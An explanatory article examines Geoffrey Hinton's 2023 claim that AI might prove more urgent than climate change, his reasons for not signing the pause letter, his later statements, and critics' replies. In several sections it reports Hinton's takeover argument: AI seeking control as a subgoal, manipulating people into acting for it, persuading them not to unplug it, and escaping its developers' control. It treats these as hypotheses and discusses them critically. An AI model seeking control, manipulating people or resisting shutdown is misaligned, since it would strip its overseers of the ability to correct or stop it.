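# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 claim that AI may be a more urgent threat than climate change

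## What did Hinton say about AI and climate change, and why?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). On 5 May 2023, four days after news broke that he had left Google, he told the news agency Reuters that AI might turn out to be a more urgent threat to humanity than climate change. Newspapers in several countries reprinted the interview, largely because a man journalists called a "godfather of AI" was warning about what his own field might produce.

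Hinton spent his career on neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or "weights". A network learns by adjusting its weights. In 1986 he published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers still train chatbots this way. In 2012 Hinton and two students built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million, as Metz (2023) recounted in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and in 2024 he won a Nobel Prize in Physics.

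Hinton worked for Google half time for ten years. He denied from the start that his departure was the protest many people took it for. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote on Twitter that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on Google, and that the company had acted "very responsibly". He gave Lazarus (2023) a fuller explanation in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator: at 75 he found technical work harder, his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and anyone who works for an organisation censors himself a little. In an oral-history interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he said he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people.

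### The Reuters interview

Martin Coulter's short Reuters report, which The Star carried as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, quotes Hinton on climate only twice. Hinton first said that he did not want to devalue climate change or tell anyone to stop worrying about it, and he called it "a huge risk too". He then said of AI, "But I think this might end up being more urgent." The words "I think" mark this as an opinion, "might" marks it as a possibility, and "end up" refers to the future. Hinton did not say that AI was already the more urgent problem in May 2023, or that it was the bigger one, though Daniel (2023) appeared within three days under the headline *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*.

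Hinton also said it is very easy to recommend what to do about climate change: stop burning carbon, and "eventually things will be okay", whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Coulter placed this remark straight after the comparison, so most readers will take it as the reason for the comparison. But Coulter introduces it only with "He added", and Hinton may have meant it as a further difference between the two problems.

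Later in the Reuters report, Hinton dismissed a pause in AI research as unrealistic, then said he was among those who think AI is an existential risk. This means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, including loss of control to machines. He said the risk was close enough that people should already be working very hard, and spending heavily, to find out what can be done. He wanted politicians involved as well as the heads of technology companies. He did not give Reuters a probability or a date.

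### The argument behind the remark

Hinton gave many interviews in the first half of May 2023, and together they supply most of what the Reuters report lacks. His reasoning comes to four premises:

1. AI may come to surpass people in intelligence.
2. AI that surpassed people might take control away from them.
3. This may happen fairly soon.
4. Nobody knows how to prevent it.

From these he concluded that people should put large resources into the problem at once.

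Hinton had long expected AI to surpass people eventually, but in 2023 he began to think that digital systems might already learn better than brains do. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the imitations he was building. He described what changed his mind in a television interview on 9 May, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). Google's chatbot PaLM could explain why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a private test of understanding. He was also struck that the networks behind chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet held thousands of times more general knowledge than any person.

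Hinton dwelt most on how digital systems share what they learn. When 10,000 identical copies of one network run on separate hardware, each copy can read different data and work out how its weights should change. The copies then exchange those changes and all adopt the same new weights, so every copy benefits from what any one of them has read. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher has to use sentences instead of copying her connections into a pupil's head. Hinton estimated that sentences carry hundreds of bits a second, while the machines share trillions, a ratio of roughly ten billion to one.

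This explains well how a chatbot can know so much, but it is a weaker argument that the machine learns *better*. A large model has read more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, while a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of that, so the brain may still get more out of each example. The pooling also happens during training, and the chatbots of 2023 ran on fixed weights once they were in use. Knowledge is also only one part of intelligence. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton acknowledged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, reasoned less well than a person, though he expected rapid improvement. In a Guardian interview reposted by Technology Times, he also acknowledged that language models might stall once they had used up the text on the web.

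Hinton used subgoals to explain why a more intelligent machine would take control. Subgoals are the intermediate aims that a system sets itself to reach the aim people gave it. He expected developers to let AI systems form subgoals because that makes the systems efficient, and he thought one subgoal, gaining more control, would be useful for nearly everything. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping his spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby gains a little power over her, which helps with whatever else he wants.

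Hinton also argued that such a system would not need a body or weapons. In a talk on 3 May at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review, he said that models will have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, so that even without access to any levers "they can certainly get us to pull levers" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). He pointed out that a person who can manipulate others can invade a building in Washington without going there, evidently referring to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

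Hinton also argued from evolution that if several human-level systems existed and one began copying itself, the system best at copying would crowd out the rest, and kindness to humans would not obviously help it. The analogy is loose because viruses copy themselves on their own, whereas in 2023 companies decided which models ran on their computers and kept the ones customers would pay for. The selection Hinton described begins only after a system has escaped its owners' control, so it can make a loss of control worse but does little to explain how one would start.

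The subgoal argument is the stronger of the two. It gives a reason why a capable system with almost any aim might seek control, even without malice. It does not establish that real systems would pursue aims so single-mindedly, or that developers could not train the tendency out of them. Hinton replied by asking for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He could think of one, a baby and its mother, and in that case evolution had wired the mother to be unable to bear the crying. Many leaders direct people cleverer than themselves, but the differences among humans are small compared with the gap Hinton had in mind, which was more like the one between a person and a frog.

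Hinton did not give Reuters a timeline, but he gave estimates in other interviews. He had long thought that machines with greater general intelligence than people were 30 to 50 years away. In the Guardian interview, he put the critical period five to 20 years ahead (2028 to 2043, counting from May 2023), but did not rule out one or two years, or 100. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gave the same range, and he told Lazarus "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". By 27 May, he was saying that it might be only five years, in a radio interview published as KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023).

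Hinton's range for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people includes both one year and 100, so it is hardly a forecast. By his own account, he was no longer confident that such machines were far off, partly because he had compared the AI of five years earlier with the AI of 2023 and projected the difference forward. The range is not an estimate of when a catastrophe would happen. When he talked to PBS about a world with no people left in it, he spoke of a few hundred years, and only as a possibility.

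Hinton told the EmTech audience that he wished he had a simple solution to push, but he did not have one. Daniel quotes him as saying he was not sure there was a solution at all. The closest he came to suggesting a way to find one was on PBS, where he said that the people building these systems should run many small experiments on them as they go, before the systems are out of control. He reasoned that anyone who has written a computer program knows how quickly testing it exposes false beliefs about it.

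### What "urgent" can mean

Someone who calls a danger urgent may mean that it is likely, severe or close, or that nobody knows what to do about it. Hinton's remarks address some of these much more than others.

Strictly speaking, urgency is about how soon people must act for the action to help. Suppose a harm would arrive in *T* years, and finding and implementing a remedy would take *L* years. Work then has to begin within *T* − *L* years. If the harm is ten years off and the remedy takes three, work can wait seven years. If the remedy takes 15, work should have begun five years ago. The likelihood and severity of the harm determine how much effort it deserves, but they don't change when work has to begin.

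Hinton had a rough estimate of how soon more intelligent machines might arrive, and he held that nobody could estimate *L*. Because *L* may be long, that is a sound reason to begin research early, but it doesn't change how large or how distant the harm is. Doctors lack a cure for many mild and rare diseases, and nobody calls those diseases urgent for that reason. If controlling superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) turned out to be impossible, early research could at best reveal that, and the only remedy left would be not to build it.

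The formula also makes it hard to call AI the more urgent threat, because climate change is already doing harm and a timely response had to start decades ago. The comparison works better if it is about how much harm a delay would do. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds about 0.02°C of warming, so a year's delay makes the problem slightly worse (though some of these small increases may tip an ice sheet past recovery). If Hinton was right about AI takeover, a year's delay might decide whether people kept control, and there would be no second attempt. He did not spell this out to Reuters. It is the most charitable way to read him, and it depends far more on his premises about takeover than on the lack of a remedy.

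Hinton said very little that May about how likely this was. He told Lazarus that there was now "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, but at first refused to give a number. When pressed, he offered what he admitted was a sloppy version of Pascal: with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, one should say 50 per cent. The Guardian likewise reported him as putting the odds closer to a coin toss than people would like. A number reached this way reflects only ignorance, and it depends on how the alternatives are divided. The chance that AI kills humanity is a half if the alternatives are that it does or does not, but a third if they are that AI kills humanity, rules it, or stays under control. On PBS a few days later, Hinton said that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He gave more definite percentages in later years.

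Hinton was clear that AI could cause human extinction, but he didn't compare its severity with that of climate change, which he called a huge risk without saying how huge. He would have needed a probability for each to rank them by expected harm, and he gave Reuters neither. In a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, he described the existential threat as "longer term", in contrast to AI dangers that people already recognised, such as fake videos. This need not be a retreat from his 2023 claim, because a more distant threat can still call for work today if the work takes long enough.

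### Whether things would "eventually be okay"

Hinton's remedy for climate change, to stop burning carbon, corresponds roughly to what climate scientists call net zero, the state in which human activity adds no more carbon dioxide to the air than it removes. Fossil fuels are the largest human source of greenhouse gases, but cleared forests, cement works, cattle and rice fields also emit them.

At net zero, warming roughly stops because two slow processes nearly cancel each other. The oceans are still warming in response to the carbon dioxide already in the air, which tends to raise surface temperatures. Meanwhile, oceans and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, and its falling concentration has a cooling effect. Hinton was right to that extent, and this is encouraging because past carbon emissions do not commit us to much further warming.

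But even after warming stops, temperatures stay close to their peak for centuries unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air on a vast scale. The seas keep rising because heat continues to spread into the deep ocean and ice sheets respond slowly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the research, estimated in 2021 that sea level would rise by two to three metres over the following 2,000 years even if warming stopped at 1.5°C. For people in a low-lying delta, "eventually" is a very long time. Some losses are permanent. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in a summary that Desdemona Despair reposted in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), warns that each further fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible change in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral.

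The larger weakness is that he took too much comfort from knowing the remedy. In October 2026 UNEP projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The figure for current policies was the same in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the new national pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent even if carried out in full. A month after UNEP published its projections, governments at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya failed to agree on a proposed pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

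People know what to do about climate change but do too little of it. Hinton thought in 2023 that they did not know what to do about AI, but he expected that acting would be easier once they did. He told PBS that nobody in Washington or Beijing wants machines to take over, so countries should cooperate to prevent it, as they had cooperated to avoid nuclear war. Climate change gives some reason to doubt this. Every country stands to lose from warming too, but each pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. A laboratory or government that slowed its AI work for safety would face much the same trade-off.

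## Why did he not sign the letter calling for a pause?

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had offered a way around that trade-off, because if every leading laboratory slowed down at once, none would lose its place to the others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

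By 5 May, the day of the Reuters interview, 27,565 people had signed the letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and John Hopfield, the physicist who would share the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hinton. Three of the prominent signatories worked at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

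### March: still at Google

Hinton gave notice to Google in April, so he was still an employee when the letter came out. The New York Times (2023) reported that he had not signed it and did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. The DeepMind signatures suggest that Alphabet did not forbid its staff to sign, so he probably held back out of personal principle. He later told PBS that it isn't honest to take a company's money and then completely ignore its interests.

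The newspaper paraphrased him here, and the same article had led him to deny on Twitter that he left Google in protest. He soon added that he had perhaps overreacted and was "just correcting a nuance", according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction.

Hinton himself gave a different reason when two interviewers asked, and he did not mention his job in either answer. On 2 May he told CNN (2023) that he had not signed because if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. A week later he told PBS that he had thought the request "completely unrealistic".

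Hinton's job at Google and his opposition to a pause may both be reasons he didn't sign, but his opposition explains more. The letter was still open after he left Google, and its signatures passed 30,000 that month, yet he did not add his name. His job can explain why he kept quiet in March, but not why he argued against a pause in May.

### May: why he opposed a pause

The Reuters report includes Hinton's view that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", but not his reasons. His main reason, which he gave elsewhere, was competition. Allyn (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*, quotes him as saying that the research "will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", because it promises such large gains in productivity. He thought companies were in the same position. According to MIT Sloan, he said in his EmTech talk that nobody living under capitalism can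 stop Google from competing with Microsoft.

He also doubted that anyone could police a pause. He told CNN that it is "very hard to verify" whether people are doing the work, and he had already told The New York Times that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI could be developed by companies or countries in secret. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, offered a partial answer in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It proposed measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, and pausing training runs above some threshold. Runs of that size need thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months, which are harder to hide than a computer program. But the letter asked for a verifiable pause to begin immediately, and no government was keeping track of such chips in the spring of 2023, so Hinton was right to doubt that a pause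 could be policed on that timetable.

His third reason was that AI would do too much good to stop developing it. On 5 May, the day of the Reuters interview, he told PBS NewsHour that stopping would be "a big mistake", Bennett and Cuevas reported. He imagined an AI doctor that had seen a few hundred million patients, including many with the same rare disease as yours. He also expected AI to help design more efficient solar cells and to help scientists understand climate change. The same day, he wrote on Twitter that people should continue to develop AI while putting "comparable resources into making sure it's safe", Daniel reported. He told PBS that about 99 per cent of the money was going into development and 1 per cent into the dangers, and that the split should be more like 50–50.

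This last argument doesn't fit the letter very well. Hinton described it to CNN as a petition "saying we should stop working on A.I.", but the institute wanted to stop only the largest training runs, at a handful of companies, for six months. Hospitals could have kept developing software to read scans, and OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4. A six-month pause would have delayed whatever benefits depended on larger models, which is much less harmful than losing them.

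Hinton did not always sound opposed to a pause. In a New York Times interview in late April, he said of the companies, "I don’t think they should scale this up more" until they understood whether they could control it. That is close to what the letter asked for, with a stricter condition than six months. He also told the EmTech audience that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect companies to do so. Perhaps he wanted them to stop scaling up, did not believe they would, and so recommended something else. That reading fits most of what he said that spring, but he also called stopping a mistake, which goes further than predicting that nobody would stop.

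### Can a risk be close and a pause still be wrong?

Someone can consistently call a danger existential and close while rejecting one proposed remedy, because they may think the remedy is impossible, useless or harmful in itself. Hinton thought a pause was impossible, and events supported his view, since the laboratories did not pause.

His alternative was compatible with a pause, however. In the earlier formula, a pause lengthens *T*, the time before the harm arrives, while more money for safety research may shorten *L*, the time needed to find a remedy. Both give people more time in which to start. Hinton put the critical period five to 20 years away, so a six-month pause would have added between 2.5 and 10 per cent to that time, a modest but real gain if nobody knows how long the research will take.

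The obstacle that Hinton thought would defeat a pause also applies to spending half the money on safety, because a company that moved half its budget from development to safety would fall behind competitors that did not. He came close to conceding this in an interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024). He said that if one of the big companies pulled out of the race, the others would keep going, and he doubted that they would set aside about a third of their computing power for safety tests. But he thought they might not object "if all of them had to do it".

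The pause letter already relied on that idea. Its signatories wrote that if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". A national law that binds every company would remove the problem between Google and Microsoft, but not the one between the United States and China. Hinton told The New York Times that the race would not stop without some kind of global regulation, which might be impossible. The institute answered this kind of objection in its FAQs, arguing that six months is too short for other countries to catch up and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument works only for a short pause, so Hinton's objection gets stronger the longer a national pause lasts, and the institute admitted that the safeguards it wanted would take more than six months.

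Minutes after telling CNN that China would not stop, Hinton said that the US and China should be able to agree on keeping AI from taking control, a hope he repeated on PBS. The two statements are compatible if he had in mind an agreement to share safety research. A government that breaks a pause in secret gains an advantage, but one that discovers how to control superintelligence has good reason to tell its rivals, because an accident in their countries would be a disaster for it too. Hinton did not draw this distinction on air, however, and an agreement that left both countries racing would depend on the research succeeding in time.

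Like Hinton, some of the letter's supporters did not expect it to bring about a pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. Musk told a conference in France that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to a pause but wanted to call for one "for the record", as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton told PBS that the letter was maybe a sensible way of getting media attention. He and Tegmark therefore differed partly on whether to sign a demand that they expected everybody to refuse.

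### What he signed later

On 30 May 2023, less than four weeks after the Reuters interview, Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk. The statement, a single sentence from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, declares that the whole world should give priority to reducing the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, as it should with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, Hinton's and Bengio's names headed the list, while their fellow Turing laureate Yann LeCun did not sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which was easy for them because the statement does not commit anyone to a pause or any other measure.

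The statement does not mention climate change. We can infer little about Hinton's view from this, since other people drafted the sentence he signed, and "such as" leaves room for other risks. The statement also ranks AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them, so it does not directly support his remark that AI might prove more urgent than climate change. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, also signed it.

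In October 2025 Hinton went much further by signing a statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement came from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and SiliconANGLE (2025) name him among the signatories. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project.

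This demand is narrower than the pause letter's because it covers only superintelligence, but far stronger because it has no end date. The narrower scope fits Hinton's view that AI's benefits are too great to give up, since nobody needs superintelligence to read scans or predict floods. But his other two objections from 2023 also apply to it. China would have to comply, and inspectors would find a ban on superintelligence harder to check than a ban on training anything larger than GPT-4, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. If a six-month pause was utterly unrealistic, this demand was too. Hinton had apparently become more willing to sign a demand because he thought it was right, whether or not he expected governments to meet it.

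The letter he signed on 13 October 2026 is more practical. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking, and to record when containment fails. Containment means keeping a model within the computers and permissions its developers have given it. A record of these failures would give outsiders some of the information Hinton thought they could not get in 2023, and the body could start work even if no laboratory stopped training new models.

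### Slowing down, and the argument from China

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed similar views. Wood (2026) counted Hinton among the supporters in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*. But Hinton still insisted in a podcast interview on 6 October that AI could not really be halted and that people should not refuse to use it because of the risks, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wanted governments to regulate the most advanced models like new medicines, requiring companies to prove a model safe before releasing it.

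Such a rule would slow any company that could not produce the proof, but it applies when a system is released, whereas the pause letter was about training. A system able to escape its developers' control might do so in the laboratory, before anyone had applied for approval.

The strongest description of his position comes from a journalist. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, her report of 20 November for Channel 4 News, Kennedy (2026) wrote that Hinton was "definitely in the 'slow it down, fast' camp" and was not convinced by Anthropic's case for carrying on in case China gets there first. Both descriptions are in her words. On this subject, she quotes him only asking whether you would go and work for a company that worries more about safety, hoping it gets there first, "Or would you just try and slow everything down anyway?" His wording favours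 slowing down, but he doesn't answer the question. He also told her that people were not putting nearly enough effort into learning how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI, which is much what he had said in 2023.

If Kennedy's paraphrase is accurate, Hinton now doubts an argument he used himself on CNN in 2023. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made nearly the same argument in September 2026. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Johnson argued that a moratorium would end America's lead over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Two months later Hinton told the American television programme Firing Line that it was absurd to let the companies regulate themselves.

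He does not seem to have explained publicly why the argument about China persuades him less than it did. He may now think better of Beijing. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 titled its translation of the Firing Line interview *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), after a remark that China understands AI far more deeply than the American government does. A government that understands the danger is more likely to cooperate in a slowdown. He may also think that less time is left. He told Firing Line that he used to expect superintelligence in ten or 20 years, but that people at the big technology companies now feared it might arrive within the next few. A six-month delay would be a much larger share of the time left than it seemed in 2023.

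## How did others respond to the comparison?

Most people encountered Hinton's remark through headlines, which varied in accuracy. The Reuters headline, which The Star reprinted, kept the "may" and put "more urgent" in quotation marks. PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023) also kept both terms. Fortune's headline of 8 May dropped them, saying that Hinton "says his technology is a bigger threat than climate change". In the article, Daniel wrote that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." But within the first four paragraphs he also quoted Hinton's own words, including the caveats, which showed that the headline was wrong.

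Other outlets made the same change. Tech Newsday's *Hinton says AI a greater threat than climate change* (2023) appeared a day later, and HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* turned his remark about urgency into one about how worried he was. The distortion also suited people with opposite politics. Legal Insurrection, a conservative American blog, reported that Hinton had asserted that AI was "a bigger threat to humanity", and Radio Ecoshock, a climate programme, told its audience that he considered the immediate threat of AI "a much greater danger".

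A less urgent threat can still do more damage, so someone could accept Hinton's guess about the future and still think climate change the worse of the two. Fortune gave its readers a ranking that seemed to belittle climate change, which Hinton had taken care not to do.

### The first answers

Few people seem to have responded to the comparison itself in May and June 2023. Critics mostly objected to Hinton's warnings in general, and some had done so before he mentioned climate change. On 3 May, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) already reported that not everyone in the field thought the situation was so dire.

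Meredith Whittaker gave one of the sharpest replies to Hinton, but she was not answering the comparison, because Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* came out on the day of the Reuters interview. She is president of the Signal Foundation, which is behind the Signal messaging app, and Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly for organising staff against a military drone contract. According to the extract in *AI summer two views*, she saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness" and pointed out that people can still unplug the servers. She mentioned climate only in passing, when she added that data centres can flood.

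Her point about consciousness doesn't address Hinton's argument, which depends on a system pursuing subgoals effectively, whether or not it feels anything. Her point about unplugging does address it, and his answer was that a clever enough system would persuade people not to unplug it.

Whittaker was angrier about Hinton's remark on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Hasnain, a blogger who reposted part of the interview, quotes Whittaker as finding it "stunning" that anyone would say this about harms already affecting Black people, women and disabled people. The Daily Dot collected similar complaints from people who recalled that Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell had spoken up while still at Google and had lost their jobs.

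The climate campaigner Bill McKibben came closest to addressing the comparison. When McKibben signed the one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, asked him whether it might draw attention away from the climate cause. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time. He did not rank the two. In October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a milder comparison than Hinton's, saying that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

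### Present harm and conjecture

Critics of the comparison most often point out that climate change is killing people now, while no AI has taken over anything. Prideaux (2026), in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, describes a gathering in the weeks after floods in Nepal. A few people were worrying about friends who had not answered their calls, while others huddled round a phone showing a meme about a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

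The argument for calling takeover a conjecture is that it requires several things to happen in turn. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, breaks it into an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself; the superintelligence that results; and lethal misalignment, in which that system's aims prove deadly to people. The probability of all three is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. If each of these is one in ten, the probability of all three is one in a thousand. El Louadi is criticizing two 2025 publications that treat disaster as almost certain, which Hinton never did.

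*Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to a Nature editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", is based on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives, for example, amounts to eight million expected deaths.

That seems right, but the same arithmetic would oblige people to worry about any imagined apocalypse that nobody can rule out. The evidence for climate change is stronger because physicists can calculate how much heat extra carbon dioxide traps and check the answer against measured temperatures. Nobody can calculate the chance that a superintelligent system would seize control. It is therefore fair to call the takeover argument conjecture, but that isn't a reason to put off research that might produce better evidence.

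Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, gives a different reply that is very nearly Hinton's. Hopkins had written that AI was a bigger priority than climate change, then decided that this was too broad. Fortune's headline needed the same correction. He now writes that people who argue about which threat is bigger are arguing about magnitude when the real difference is time. He calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge.

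### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A second objection is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "Distraction Argument". Some critics add that the distraction suits AI companies, which look responsible while facing less pressure over their existing products. In a tweet that Meyer quoted, the computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms that corporations are doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

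Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten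 years (in the second and third experiments), and how great the impact would be.

If talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, those who read the headlines about existential risk should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
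| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure is statistically significant after the researchers correct for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it is in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce. The −0.42 is the one result that looks like distraction, but it narrowly misses significance after that correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, participants still thought AI more likely to cause the immediate harms.

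This is decent evidence that frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it covers ratings after a handful of headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich press office that talking about distant dangers need not make people less watchful for current ones, a more cautious claim than her paper's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the data when it cites the paper as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

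The critics were mostly talking about powerful people rather than the public. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that technology executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing, and describes talk of existential risk as a "highly convenient" way for them to avoid addressing known harms. She is worried about which problems powerful people choose to deal with, and a survey of the public can't settle that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether funding, regulation and the political agenda are affected. However, Lennard shows only that a distraction would be convenient, not that one has occurred.

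Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether worry about AI displaces worry about climate change, the question that matters most for Hinton's comparison. They list "importance of other societal issues" among the 19 outcomes they measured, but their article reports no result for it. An experiment could test this quite easily by showing people the headlines about existential risk and then asking how much the government should spend on cutting emissions.

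Polling gives only a rough idea of how the public ranks AI and climate change as threats. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities (2024), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 38 per cent, while 17 per cent chose AI or robots. The question was about likelihood, not urgency, and the poll predates most of the developments that have since frightened people about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If they are right, such warnings may do little to displace other concerns.

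### AI's own emissions

Some critics argue that AI worsens climate change, so the two threats do not compete. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed "fueling climate collapse" among the harms critics already blamed on AI. Hertsgaard (2026), a climate journalist, wrote in The Nation in April that the AI boom was shaping up as "a bust for climate survival".

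Data centres have had a real but modest direct effect on warming so far. Friedman (2026), in *Discussion with Claude on AI and global warming*, gives them 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions now and a projected 1 per cent in 2030, without saying whose projection it is. If the projection is right, data centres would emit 400 million of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, adding about 0.0002°C of warming annually. But emissions need to fall steeply by 2035, and each new source means that somebody else has to cut more.

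The usual defence is that AI's climate benefits will make up for its emissions. An investor made that case in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), and Hinton expected AI to help design better solar cells. The best answer comes from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which Friedman quotes as saying that climate research uses a tiny share of AI computing, while the growth in emissions comes from chatbots, advertising and office tools. Claude compared using the science to defend the whole build-out to defending a new airport because one of its flights carries medical supplies.

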